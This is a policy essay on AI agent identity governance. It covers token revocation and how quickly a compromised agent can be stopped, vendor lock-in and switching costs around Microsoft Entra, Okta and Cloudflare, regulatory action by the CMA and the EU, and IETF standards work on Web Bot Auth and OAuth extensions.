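Certificate authorities also once tried to vouch for more than a domain. They sold "extended validation" certificates after checking a company's legal identity, and browsers displayed the company's name in the address bar. According to Mozilla, research showed that these certificates gave people a false sense of security that criminals exploited. Mozilla was arguing against Article 45 when it made this point, but none of its major competitors has displayed the company's name in the address bar since 2019 either. A "verified" label on an agent could mislead people in the same way if they take it as a promise of good behaviour.

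The web also divides the work between authorities, which issue certificates, and browser makers, which judge the authorities. Microsoft issues an agent's identity, calculates its risk and refuses its tokens itself. If Microsoft registered agents carelessly, no root programme could remove it. Another service could stop accepting logins from Entra, but it would lock out every customer who uses them.

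Cloudflare's role is the closest to that of browser makers, because it checks signatures made with other companies' keys and applies the result to a large part of the web. But Cloudflare assesses each agent's operator directly, whereas browser makers leave the checking of individual websites to certificate authorities. It also has less power over operators than browser makers have over certificate authorities, because an agent it rejects can still visit sites that don't use its settings.

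### How quickly can someone stop an agent?

Google could take months to remove Entrust because the danger was gradual, but an administrator whose agent is deleting files needs to stop it in seconds.

Suppose an attacker takes over an agent just after it receives an access token that lasts an hour. The agent acts every two seconds. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so it can take another 1,800 actions if nothing but expiry stops it. If the administrator notices after 20 minutes and blocks new tokens, the old one still works for 40 minutes, enough for 1,200 actions. A shorter lifetime reduces the damage but requires more tokens:

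| Token lifetime | Most actions before expiry | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1,800 | 24 |
| 15 minutes | 450 | 96 |
| 5 minutes | 150 | 288 |
| 1 minute | 30 | 1,440 |

These figures assume that the identity provider refuses to renew the token. If nobody has noticed the attack, the agent will get a new one.

Revoking the token could stop the agent at its next action, but only if the service finds out. On the web, checking whether a certificate has been revoked takes time, reveals which sites people visit and sometimes gets no answer. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* found that the standard methods went mostly unused and that browser makers sent out their own lists of blocked certificates instead. Authorities must revoke some certificates within 24 hours, but the CA/Browser Forum admits that they don't always do so. In its 2025 ballot, the Forum calls expiry dates "incredibly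 reliable" by comparison, which is one reason for the move to 47-day certificates.

Live checks are more practical for agents, because a company's identity provider and its purchasing system already work together. But they fail if the identity provider goes offline, and the purchasing system must then either reject every agent or accept tokens it can't check.

Disabling an agent in Entra stops it from getting new tokens. Microsoft also offers continuous access evaluation, which alerts participating services to critical events so that they can reject a token before it expires. Microsoft warns that an alert can take up to 15 minutes, long enough for 450 actions in the example. Services that don't participate will keep accepting the token until it expires.

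Okta's gateway can be faster, because once an administrator blocks the agent there, its next call through the gateway fails.

Expiring signatures don't limit a bad agent under Web Bot Auth, even if each lasts only a minute, because the agent signs its own requests and can make a new signature at any time. To stop this, the agent's maker can remove the public key from the key directory, though a site that kept a copy may accept the key for a while longer. If the maker is the problem, sites have to block the agent themselves or rely on Cloudflare to do it.

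### Evidence, notice and somewhere else to go

People accepted the removal of Symantec and Entrust partly because they could check the case against the two companies. The incident reports were public, Google published its reasons, and customers knew the removal dates in advance. DigiNotar's customers got almost no notice, but that was an emergency, and Mozilla explained the removal within the week.

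Agent programmes have some of these protections, mostly for changes to products and settings. Microsoft and Cloudflare both gave weeks of warning, Microsoft for its ready-made access policies and Cloudflare for its new agent defaults. Companies are less consistent when they cut off a particular agent. Amazon gave public reasons for blocking Muse, but Meta disputed one of the main ones, and outsiders had no shared record to consult.

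The nearest equivalent to a browser maker's decision to distrust a certificate authority came in August 2025, when Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its verified bots and published its evidence. Cloudflare had set up new websites that barred all bots, asked Perplexity about them and received detailed answers. It accused Perplexity of disguising some of its crawlers as ordinary Chrome browsers. Perplexity denied this and said that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for its own. Other people could assess Cloudflare's test, whereas most agents are blocked without evidence that outsiders can assess. But Cloudflare announced the removal after it had taken effect, and neither side had to answer questions in a forum like Mozilla's discussion group.

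An identity provider won't always be able to publish all its evidence for cutting off an agent. Certificates are already public, but the record of an agent's actions may contain a company's orders or a patient's appointments. The provider could still publish how many agents it cuts off and for what kinds of reasons, and show the detailed evidence to the agent's owner.

Google's treatment of Entrust would be easier to copy. A catalogue or identity provider that lost confidence in an agent platform could refuse its new agents while letting existing ones run until their owners moved them elsewhere. This would be too slow to stop an attack in progress, but it would be a suitable response to a platform that keeps missing security deadlines.

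Moving an agent to another platform would be harder than switching certificate authorities was for Entrust's customers. Certificates from different authorities are nearly interchangeable, so a website can install a new one without its visitors noticing. An agent may depend on one platform for its identity, permissions and connections to other software, and its owner would have to rebuild all of them elsewhere.

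## Lock-in and dependence on a few vendors

Lock-in is a customer's dependence on a vendor because leaving costs more than staying, even when a rival is better or cheaper. A company that would have to rebuild its agents to change vendors, for example, may put up with prices and rules it dislikes. Customers of an identity provider signed up voluntarily and can cancel, so the provider's rules are de facto regulation only for those who are locked in.

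Lock-in depends on how hard it is for customers to leave a vendor, so a large market share doesn't prove it. A certificate authority could supply most of the web's certificates and still lose a customer in an afternoon, whereas a hospital may be stuck for years with scheduling software from a firm that has 2% of the market.

Bundling means selling several products together for one price. It makes rival products look expensive, because the customer has already paid for the vendor's version, but it doesn't in itself make switching vendors harder.

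A single point of failure is a component whose breakdown stops everything that relies on it. A company with a monthly contract may be free to leave its identity provider, but its staff still can't log in when the provider's system fails.

### What it costs to leave

A customer stays with a vendor while the cost of switching exceeds the savings it expects from leaving. Suppose a company has 400 agents, and moving each one to a rival platform takes 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. The rival charges $10 less per agent per month. Switching would cost $480,000 and save $4,000 a month, so the company would need ten years to recover the cost.

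- Moving costs 400 × 12 × $100 = $480,000.
- The company then saves 400 × $10 × 12 = $48,000 a year.
- The move takes ten years to pay for itself.

Few companies plan their software ten years ahead, so this company stays with its current vendor. If a shared identity format cut the migration work to two hours per agent, moving would cost $80,000 and pay for itself in 20 months.

The number of agents doesn't affect these results. The payback time is the cost of moving one agent divided by the monthly saving on it, or $1,200 ÷ $10 = 120 months, so a company with four agents would also wait ten years. In practice it would probably wait longer, because some costs, such as learning the new system, don't shrink with the number of agents.

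If the company spreads the cost of moving over three years, its current vendor can charge about $33 more per agent per month than an equally good rival ($1,200 ÷ 36) before leaving becomes worthwhile. With the shared format, the limit is less than $6.

A vendor can also use that freedom to impose rules. Suppose it starts requiring human approval for some task, which costs the company $20 in staff time per agent per month. The company would reluctantly comply if switching vendors took 12 hours of work per agent, but it would have good reason to leave if switching took two.

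Real decisions about switching vendors are less certain. The rival may raise its prices once the company has moved, and the current vendor may offer a discount to a customer that threatens to leave. An agent might also fail during the changeover, which matters more if it runs payroll than if it orders toner.

### What is hard to move

Suppose the employer wants to move its toner agent from Entra to another identity provider. The new provider can create an identity for the agent in seconds. But the purchasing system and the gateway recognise only the old identity, so someone has to change each to accept the new one.

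Policies are harder to move because vendors define their terms differently. Another vendor may calculate risk levels from different evidence than Microsoft does, so the same rule against high-risk agents could block different agents. An administrator has to work out what the old rule was for and write a new one.

The employer can export its audit logs, but the new vendor's search tools may not read them properly, so the employer may have to keep paying for the old system until it no longer needs the records. The new platform will also lack a baseline for how often the agent orders toner, so its early warnings about unusual behaviour may be unreliable.

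Approvals record what particular people agreed to. The office manager agreed to be the agent's sponsor, and an administrator gave it permission to use the purchasing system. The company may have to ask them again, and for 400 agents, much of the work would be waiting for replies.

Connectors that use MCP, which many vendors support, should be easier to move. But their keys may be in the old vendor's vault, and outside services may have to issue new ones.

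A format that covered only identity records would therefore save much less than 10 of the 12 hours. To save 10 hours, it would also have to carry policies, permissions and connector settings, and both vendors would have to interpret them the same way.

### How concentrated the market is

The best figures are for cloud computing. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), finished a long investigation of that market in July 2025. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) estimated these shares of supply for 2024, covering the UK and the European Economic Area:

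| | Microsoft | AWS | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw computing, such as processing and storage | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| Platforms for building and running applications | 20–30% | 10–20% | 5–10% |

Services for building agents are more like the platforms in the second row, where the market is less concentrated. But the CMA noted that smaller companies selling such platforms rely on the raw computing in the first row, much of which Microsoft and AWS supply.

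Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year. This alone doesn't prove lock-in, because satisfied customers also stay, but the CMA had other evidence. Many customers thought switching would cost more than it was worth, and their staff's skills didn't transfer easily between clouds. Microsoft and AWS had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, which is hard to do if customers can easily leave. Large customers often use more than one cloud but still spend most of their cloud budget with one provider.

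These figures don't measure workforce identity, the market in which Entra and Okta compete. The CMA did find that Microsoft had significant market power in several software products that customers couldn't or wouldn't give up. One was Windows Server, which includes the functions of Active Directory, Microsoft's older system for managing staff accounts. According to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the CMA was still collecting evidence in November 2026 on how cloud developers use identity and access management. The evidence that a few companies dominate agent identity is therefore much weaker than the evidence that a few dominate cloud computing.

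### Microsoft starts charging for agent policies

Microsoft began selling Agent 365 on 1 May 2026 for $15 per user per month. It then required the product for applying Conditional Access policies to agents. According to Microsoft's June notice, *New service plans for Conditional Access and ID Protection for agents* (2026), customers already using these policies without a suitable licence would need one "to continue using these capabilities". *Licensing Conditional Access* records that in August Microsoft changed its documentation to say that it requires the licence, rather than that it would do so "starting soon".

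A company that had already written policies for its agents therefore had to pay or stop using those policies. Agent 365 costs $180,000 a year for 1,000 users. If a rival offered the same controls for half that price, the company in the example above would still need more than five years to recover the $480,000 cost of moving. A company that neither pays nor moves may leave its agents with fewer controls, a worrying side effect of charging separately for a safety feature.

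Microsoft also includes Agent 365 in Microsoft 365 E7, a bundle it launched the same day. *M365 E7 to Launch May 1 for $99 Per User Per Month* (Foley, 2026) lists the bundle's main parts as the older E5 bundle of office and security software, the Copilot assistant, Agent 365, and the Entra Suite of identity and network access tools. The prices below come from Directions on Microsoft (2026), a research firm that follows the company, and *Microsoft Debuts $99 Frontier Subscription as AI Agent Adoption Soars*.

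| Product | Price per user per month |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E5 (since July 2026) | $60 |
| Copilot | $30 |
| Entra Suite | $12 |
| Agent 365 | $15 |
| All four bought separately | $117 |
| Microsoft 365 E7 | $99 |

A company with E5 and Copilot already pays $90. For another $9 it can upgrade to E7, which adds Agent 365 and the Entra Suite. Bought separately, those two cost $27. A company that wants Agent 365 but prefers to buy its other identity tools from Okta would pay Microsoft $105 for E5, Copilot and Agent 365. That is $6 more than E7, even before it pays Okta.

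This is bundling rather than lock-in, since the company hasn't yet built anything that would be hard to move. But once it has E7, its administrators will probably write their policies in Microsoft's tools, which will make leaving harder. The discount gives a company that doesn't want Copilot no reason to buy E7, because E5 and Agent 365 together cost only $75. Directions on Microsoft thinks Copilot's limited appeal so far could hold back sales of E7 too.

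### Managing other vendors' agents

Microsoft doesn't require customers to build their agents with its tools. It extends Entra identities to agents from eleven outside platforms and publishes instructions for connecting agents on AWS, Google Cloud and n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. In one method, a helper program called a sidecar runs next to the agent and gets the agent's tokens from Entra. In another, called federation, Entra accepts proof of identity from the system where the agent already runs.

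This makes it easier to change where an agent runs. The employer could move its toner agent from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's and keep the same Entra identity and many of the same policies. But each outside agent the employer connects to Entra is one more it would have to move if it left. In the earlier calculation, 400 agents might become 600, which would raise the cost of moving from $480,000 to $720,000.

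The instructions also draw customers towards Microsoft. Its guide for n8n has the customer run that tool on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. When Microsoft released Agent ID for general use, it announced guides for moving existing agents into Agent ID, both those registered as ordinary applications and those from Copilot Studio.

### The case for relying on one vendor

Microsoft maintains that it faces strong competition. Its *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) cites heavy investment by Amazon, Google, Oracle and newer cloud companies, and Google's faster growth at the end of 2025. This shows that vendors compete for new business, but not that existing customers can leave, since vendors may compete harder for customers who are likely to stay for years.

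Independent identity companies such as Okta, which works with other companies' agents and clouds, are a better reason to doubt that customers are trapped. Large companies also rarely have just one identity system. DataRobot's *Govern natively, federate outward, and what breaks across trust domains* describes a typical company with one directory for employees, another system for software, a third in a cloud account that some department opened, and several more from companies it has bought. DataRobot, which sells software for running agents, recommends that such a company govern its agents in one place and accept identities from the systems it already has.

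However, DataRobot warns that a token from one platform "may mean nothing" in a system that the platform doesn't control, and considers this problem unsolved. A company that combines several vendors faces this problem wherever an agent crosses from one vendor's system to another's. Staying with one vendor avoids much of it, so some lock-in would exist even if every vendor wanted its customers to be free to leave.

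Customers may also prefer a single vendor. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, said that customers "do not want multiple tools stitched together", according to UC Today's *Microsoft Launches $99 M365 E7 Tier and Agent 365*. Althoff was selling a bundle, but the security argument for a single control point is sound. If an agent starts deleting files, an administrator with one control point can disable it there, whereas an administrator with five systems must remember which of them gave the agent a credential. The benefit would be just as great, however, if the control point were easy to replace.

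The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering work of switching clouds, at least somewhat. A coding agent could translate hundreds of policies and test whether the new ones give the same results, but it couldn't give the office manager's consent or decide how much risk the company should accept. If it cut the work from 12 hours to six, the payback time would still be five years.

### When a shared provider fails

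In October 2025 a fault in the software that manages network addresses for one AWS database spread to many services that depended on the database. The outage lasted 15 hours and disrupted Apple, McDonald's and Epic Games, according to Wirebyte's *EU set to designate AWS and Azure as cloud gatekeepers*. Later that month, problems with Azure stopped Alaska Airlines from checking in passengers and interrupted votes in the Scottish Parliament.

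An outage at an identity provider would stop agents even if the computers they run on were working, because the agents couldn't renew their access tokens. With one-hour tokens, the toner agent would be idle for at least 14 hours of a 15-hour outage. Shorter tokens would make it stop sooner, and five-minute tokens would leave almost no time to make other arrangements.

Using two clouds is only a partial remedy. If a company runs half its agents on AWS and half on Azure but gets all their tokens from Entra, an Entra outage could stop both halves. To avoid this, the company would need a second way to issue tokens, and the systems that the agents use would have to accept those tokens too.

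A security flaw can be worse than an outage because the service seems to be working normally. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra that could have let an attacker take over almost any organisation that used it. Microsoft's services used special tokens to act for users when communicating with one another. An older Entra interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer they came from. An attacker could have used a token from a test account to pose as a Global Administrator in another organisation.

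A careful customer could have done little about this. Conditional Access didn't apply to the tokens, and an intruder who only read data through the old interface would have left no record in the victim's logs. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days of Mollema's report and said it had found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

The flaw put a huge number of organisations at risk, but Microsoft could also fix it for all of them at once. If those organisations had used a hundred smaller providers, each flaw would have affected fewer customers, but some of the providers would probably have taken longer to find and fix theirs. Dividing customers among more vendors makes a single catastrophe less likely, but doesn't necessarily make the average customer safer.

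### What the Data Act requires

The European Union's Data Act has given cloud customers a legal right to switch providers since September 2025. A provider may require no more than two months' notice. It must then normally complete the transfer within 30 days and let the customer take its data in a usable format. It may charge no more than the switch costs it, and from 12 January 2027 it may not charge at all.

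Some effects are already visible. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) reports that Microsoft now charges no more than cost for most data transfers between clouds, and that AWS has published the data formats for more than 200 of its services. The Act also creates an official collection of technical standards for making clouds work together. If Microsoft adopts any of these standards in the EU, it has promised to apply them in Britain too.

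The ban on switching charges will help customers with huge stores of data more than it helps those with many agents. If the 400 agents' logs came to two terabytes and the cloud company charged nine cents a gigabyte to move them, the fee would be $180, a tiny saving on a move that costs $480,000 in labour. Common standards could save much more, but only if they cover policies and permissions as well as data.

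### Britain investigates Microsoft's business software

The CMA's 2025 investigation recommended that the regulator consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would allow it to impose binding rules on them. In March 2026 the CMA's board chose to rely on voluntary changes for the time being. Both companies agreed to waive data transfer fees for at least 180 days for UK customers who switch, even if the customer moves only one service. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

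Some of the changes matter more for agents. AWS now lets customers use its identities with outside services, and has promised to let its MCP server accept login methods that work better with other companies' AI tools. Both companies have added support for MCP and for A2A, a protocol that lets agents communicate. The CMA thought these steps might eventually make it easier to connect applications across clouds, but said it was not yet clear how they would affect customers' choices. In October 2026 it concluded that the companies could do more.

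The board was less satisfied with Microsoft's software licences. The 2025 investigation had found that Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for its software than it charged its own cloud customers, which made rival clouds more expensive for customers who needed it. By March Microsoft had made no material progress on this, and in May the CMA opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software. The CMA wants companies to be able to combine AI tools from different suppliers with the Microsoft products they already use.

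An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) urged the CMA to treat Microsoft's office software, identity, security, cloud and AI products as one ecosystem, because business customers use them together. The provider may well compete with Microsoft, but the price of E7 supports its point. A regulator that looked only at the Entra Suite would see a $12 product with several rivals, and would miss that some customers pay less overall if they take it.

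On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status. The proposal covers five activities, and possible further work includes cloud licensing, interoperability, AI features and security software, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). The CMA published the responses on 2 December and has until 13 February 2027 to decide, according to the timetable in its *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). Designation alone wouldn't change Microsoft's licences or prices, because the CMA would still have to write specific rules.

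### The EU considers AWS and Azure

The European Commission opened investigations of AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act in November 2025. Neither service meets the Act's usual numerical tests for a gatekeeper, but the Commission can also designate a company because of its position in the market. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites lock-in, high switching costs and large, entrenched groups of users. The Commission also found that AI tools had become a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud. A year earlier, the CMA had concluded that AI played only a limited part, though it expected this to change.

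In *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, Stan (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to designate both services as gatekeepers that month, but that the decision was still a draft and could be delayed. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a final decision by early December. Once designated, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply. They could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide sales for breaking the rules, or up to 20% for repeated breaches.

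AWS objects that the Data Act already regulates cloud services and that more rules could discourage investment in Europe. The Data Act and the Digital Markets Act overlap on moving data, but the Digital Markets Act also restricts gatekeepers from favouring their own products. That could matter if a cloud company gave its own agents access that it denied to a rival's. The Commission is separately examining whether the Digital Markets Act's existing duties, which lawmakers wrote with services such as app stores and search engines in mind, work well for cloud computing. It isn't clear how much of Entra a designation of Azure would cover, since Microsoft sells Entra with both its office software and its cloud.

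## Public standards bodies and the vendors who write for them

A shared format for agents' identities and policies would make it cheaper to leave a vendor. Much of the work of writing one happens in public standards bodies, where anyone may comment on a draft. Most people who write the drafts about agents work for companies that will sell products based on them.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

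The IETF can't make anyone use its protocols, but they become hard to refuse when someone who controls access or money insists on them. Cloudflare, for example, treats an agent as verified only after its operator has registered keys for Web Bot Auth, the protocol for signing web requests. A large company may refuse to buy an agent that doesn't support OAuth.

Laws and contracts can also make companies follow a standard. NIST writes its digital identity guidelines for US federal agencies, which have to follow them, so companies that want to sell login systems to those agencies usually follow them too. Certificate authorities vote on their standards in a voluntary forum, but browser makers require them to comply with those standards.

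People who call a standard "open" may mean any of these things:

- Anyone can read the specification and build a product from it without asking permission.
- Anyone can take part in writing it, and the arguments happen in public.
- No single company decides who gets to use the systems that run on it.

Email has the first two kinds of openness but only part of the last. Anyone can read the email standards, help revise them and run a mail server. But if Gmail treats that server's messages as spam, its owner can't reach much of the public, and no standards body can overrule Gmail. John Levine made a similar comparison when the IETF discussed Web Bot Auth in November 2025, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). He thought email's reputation system was still imperfect after three decades, and that the group should study email's failed ideas as well as its successful ones.

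### Cloudflare takes its protocol to the IETF

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, but a submitted draft has no official standing. A working group may later adopt the draft, and from then on the group, not the authors, decides what it should contain. When the working group considers the draft finished, the draft goes to the IETF's steering group for approval.

In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed that agents identify themselves to sites either by signing each request or by presenting a certificate when they connect, a method known as mTLS. Cloudflare preferred signatures because they could build on a published standard and would be easier for sites to adopt. OpenAI was already signing requests from Operator, its browsing agent. That spring Meunier, the Cloudflare engineer who wrote the drafts, also brought them to the IETF's HTTP group with a working demonstration, hoping to present them and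 possibly have the group adopt them.

Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) explains that bots could start using signatures to prove their identity to the company's network on 1 July 2025. The IETF didn't hold its first session on the subject until three weeks later, in Madrid.

Minutes from the IETF (2025) record eight talks that day, seven of them by people from technology companies: Cloudflare, Google, OpenAI, the hosting company Vercel and SPIRL, which makes identity software. The other speaker came from the BBC, where bots made 23% of the requests to the main website even though the site used robots.txt to turn many of them away. Vercel was checking more than 100 bots by a mixture of methods, and its speaker said smaller companies might not have the resources to do this.

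The chairs then asked whether the IETF was the right place for the work, and 120 people said yes, one said no and six had no opinion. This was strong support for a public process but not for Cloudflare's design, since the chairs admitted in the question that the plan was still "fuzzy".

An early *DRAFT Charter* for the group suggested two of Cloudflare's drafts as starting points and stated that the new architecture "should not introduce any new 'choke points'" around the identity of bots. The final charter, which the steering group approved on 23 October 2025, does not mention Cloudflare's drafts. It replaces the sentence about choke points with a weaker promise to take care to avoid bottlenecks, which the group could keep and still create one.

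### The first meeting goes wrong

The new working group met in Montréal 12 days later. The chairs had planned detailed presentations of the proposals, but several participants wanted to know what problem they were supposed to solve. Brian Campbell thought mTLS would use fewer resources. Eric Rescorla, who later wrote a rival draft, wanted to protect sites from bots that send too much traffic without making it harder to browse anonymously. Alissa Cooper doubted that a bot's identity was a good guide to its behaviour.

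Daniel Gillmor gave the example that others kept returning to. Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, might send a bot to a shop's website to see what prices an anonymous customer gets. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could block it or show it different prices. Gillmor suspected that the main effect of Web Bot Auth would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers".

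Meunier acknowledged having jumped to a solution, but argued that the aim was also to get bots fair access to the web. The chairs dropped the presentations, and one of them, David Schinazi, conceded that they had perhaps "jumped the gun" and that many people in the room disagreed with the charter. In their slides after the meeting, IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter*, the chairs wrote that the group had no clear view of its scope. They proposed to write down the requirements before deciding whether the group needed a new charter.

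Mark Nottingham, who had introduced the subject in Madrid, took on much of that job. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) sorted the possible uses by how much people disagreed about them. Hardly anyone objected to helping sites cope with floods of requests, which a site can do without knowing who runs a bot. People disagreed about whether sites should be able to admit or refuse bots according to their identity. Some participants feared that every bot would eventually have to authenticate, which would make it harder to launch a new one. Others thought that sites deserved more control after what they saw as an onslaught of AI traffic. Nottingham added that some bots are very powerful, so it isn't obvious which side needs protection from the other.

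The group also heard rival proposals. IETF (2026) slides show that at an online meeting in 2026 it heard from Rescorla, from a company that collects data from websites, and from Dick Hardt, the editor of the OAuth 2.0 standard. The agenda for that July (IETF, 2026) allotted 40 minutes each to Meunier's draft and the one by Rescorla and Barnes, which lets a site limit bots without identifying them.

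The working group adopted the draft by Meunier and Major on 1 September 2026. Cloudflare had by then been accepting signatures for 14 months. Under its charter, the group was due to send a finished standard to the steering group in April. Rijo counts about ten months in which the group had no documents of its own while the protocol was in everyday use.

### What was still open to change?

The working group can still change anything in the draft, at least formally. The draft had also changed in some substantial ways before the group adopted it. In October 2025 Meunier changed the header that gives the location of an agent's keys, from plain text to a labelled list. A request can now carry separate signatures from, say, an agent and the remote browser it uses. But this change came more than three months after Cloudflare's launch, and Meunier and Major note that some software still sends the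 old form. The draft lets sites accept the old form but requires agents to send the new one.

In 2026 they also changed what a site should remember about an agent, from the operator's keys to the address where the operator publishes them. An operator can therefore replace a key without losing its reputation. They added two other ways to publish keys, both of which can use a page anywhere on a domain, so several small developers could share one domain and still have separate identities. The developer of the swimming pool agent wouldn't need her own domain if Cloudflare and other services accepted such an address.

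The basic idea since May 2025 has been that an operator signs its requests under a name that anyone can look up. The group could still decide to put anonymous credentials first. But OpenAI and Amazon already sign under public names, Google does so for some requests, and Visa and Mastercard have built their shopping schemes on the same signatures. Someone with a better idea in May 2025 would have been competing with a proposal and a closed trial, but by September 2026 they had to persuade all these companies to replace working software.

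Other questions, including delegation and how to revoke keys quickly, are open because the group hasn't got to them. The group also has yet to deliver a guide to operating the protocol. The guide will cover the protocol's effects on the openness of the web, and was due in August 2026, before the group had adopted the protocol.

The IETF will not decide who gets into Cloudflare's directory or what Cloudflare's default settings block. The charter excludes rating the reputation of particular bots, and Meunier and Major leave each site to decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests. Cloudflare could fully comply with the finished standard and still refuse to verify any agent it disliked. Web Bot Auth has an open specification and, since 2025, an open process, but Cloudflare has a great deal of control over how it works in practice across a large part of the web.

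### The OAuth extension behind Cross App Access

Okta's Cross App Access deals with connections between the applications that a company uses. Ordinarily an employee who wants an assistant to use another application clicks "allow" on a consent screen, and the employer may never find out. Cross App Access sends the request through the employer's identity provider instead. It relies on an extension to OAuth called the Identity Assertion Authorization Grant, which works like this:

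1. The office manager logs in to her assistant through the identity provider, which gives the assistant proof of her login.
2. The assistant sends that proof back to the identity provider and asks for access to the purchasing system on her behalf.
3. The identity provider checks the employer's policy. If the policy allows the connection, it issues a signed grant addressed to the purchasing system's authorisation server.
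4. The authorisation server checks the grant and exchanges it for an ordinary access token.

Okta's director of identity standards, Aaron Parecki, co-wrote the extension with Brian Campbell of Ping Identity, an Okta competitor, and others. Parecki (2026) lists it among seven current drafts, along with one on authentication and authorisation for AI agents. The IETF's OAuth group has adopted the extension, so Okta can't change it alone.

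Control is also less concentrated here than with Web Bot Auth. The employer writes the policy that decides whether two applications may connect, and any identity provider can support the extension. If Okta raises its prices, the employer can in principle move the same arrangement to a rival. The arrangement is more likely to disadvantage employees, whose consent is no longer required, and makers of agents that the employer hasn't approved.

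Okta still benefits, because connections that once ran directly between two applications now need a decision from the identity provider, which makes that provider more important to its customers. The extension also standardises the grant but not the policy behind it, so an employer that left Okta would have to rewrite its rules.

The same people often work on both protocols. Rifaat Shekh-Yusef chairs the Web Bot Auth group with Schinazi and the OAuth group with Hannes Tschofenig, according to an IETF (2026) notice inviting comments on a new OAuth group charter. One of the new ways to publish a Web Bot Auth key uses a document format that Parecki helped write. This overlap helps the protocols fit together, but it also means a fairly small group of specialists makes many of the decisions.

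### Who else is working on agents

Several other organisations are writing standards or guidance for agents. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication than one might expect. For instance, one IETF group is designing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, but it leaves crawler recognition to Web Bot Auth.

The W3C, which sets standards for web pages and browsers, is at an earlier stage with agent identity. W3C's *CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records an April 2026 meeting where one of its community groups saw a demonstration of MCP-I, a proposal to add identity, delegation and accountability to the Model Context Protocol. A community group can develop ideas but can't issue a W3C standard. At the same meeting, the group banned bots from its mailing list because they had been causing trouble there.

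The OpenID Foundation maintains the login standard that most identity providers use with OAuth. Its October 2025 whitepaper on agent identity, edited by South, surveyed problems and possible solutions but did not set a standard. The foundation followed it in 2026 with advice to NIST. Otsuka and colleagues consider the foundation's proposals only a partial answer. One proposal is to send a person a separate request to approve an agent's planned action, but they doubt that people could keep up with agents that work on their own at high speed.

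The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation looks after software and formats that are already in use. Anthropic gave it MCP in December 2025, when OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects. Its founding members at the highest level included these three companies, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft. Companies pay to join the foundation, whereas the IETF has no members and its mailing lists are free to join. The foundation's highest level of membership comes with a seat on the governing board, which controls the budget, while each project's maintainers make the technical decisions.

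NIST is the only government agency in this group. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre published Booth and colleagues' concept paper on agent identity. Otsuka and colleagues say the paper's direction is sound but that it gives no instructions anyone could implement. Even NIST depends on vendors for this kind of work, because its cybersecurity centre usually builds example systems from products that companies contribute.

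Vendors also coordinate outside these bodies. In September 2026 Okta formed the Blueprint Alliance with founding members including Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow and the security company CrowdStrike. *Okta advances agentic AI security through Blueprint Alliance* (Gayton, 2026) reports that the members want their security controls and warnings about risky agents to work together. Such an alliance can move faster than the IETF because it doesn't have to satisfy its critics. But if its members require other companies to adopt their shared design before connecting to their products, outsiders will have to follow rules they had no chance to discuss.

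### Have the vendors captured the process?

Two readings fit parts of this history. In one, vendors have captured the standards by bringing a finished design to a public body, which makes the design look neutral. In the other, the standards restrain vendors, who have to defend their designs in public and give up control of the text.

Counting the authors' employers supports the first reading. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes how sites could find agents' keys, and the explainer *web-bot-auth* names the employers of Meunier's co-authors on it.

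| Draft | Where the authors work |
|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth protocol | Cloudflare, Google |
| Registry of signing agents | Cloudflare (two authors), Amazon |
| Use cases | Cloudflare, according to the Madrid minutes |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | Cisco, one independent |

Cloudflare employees hold four of the eight author credits, counting Meunier twice, and employees of other large technology companies hold three. No author works for a publisher, a small bot operator or a consumer group.

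An employer isn't a perfect guide to someone's opinions, however. People take part in the IETF as individuals. Nottingham warned about choke points while presenting for Cloudflare in Madrid, and warned in Montréal that bots' reputations would build up over time, which could concentrate the market in a few established bots. The order of events is better evidence of capture. Cloudflare launched its system before the first IETF session, and the group eventually adopted a version of Cloudflare's initial draft.

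The Montréal meeting is the strongest evidence that standards bodies can restrain vendors. A few critics with no alternative product stopped discussion of a design that Cloudflare and OpenAI were already using. They got the group to examine the purpose of the work, and a rival draft later received equal time. Paul Wouters of the steering group objected from the other side. In comments collected in IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), he asked why websites should have to process information from possibly malicious bots when the bots could do the work of getting permission.

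The public process also produced a text that critics can use against the vendors. If Cloudflare started treating visitors as suspect just because they hadn't signed their requests, critics could quote its own engineer's draft, which gives sites no grounds for doing so.

The two readings differ most clearly when a standards group and a vendor disagree. If standards restrain vendors, a vendor that loses an argument should change its product. Web Bot Auth has provided no clear example of this so far. Critics delayed its adoption, but Cloudflare kept its system running and gave customers new settings for blocking agents during the delay. Apple went further with certificates, unilaterally imposing a shorter lifetime a few months after certificate authorities had voted it down. The IETF has restrained what Cloudflare's engineers can put in a standard much more than what Cloudflare can do on its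 network.

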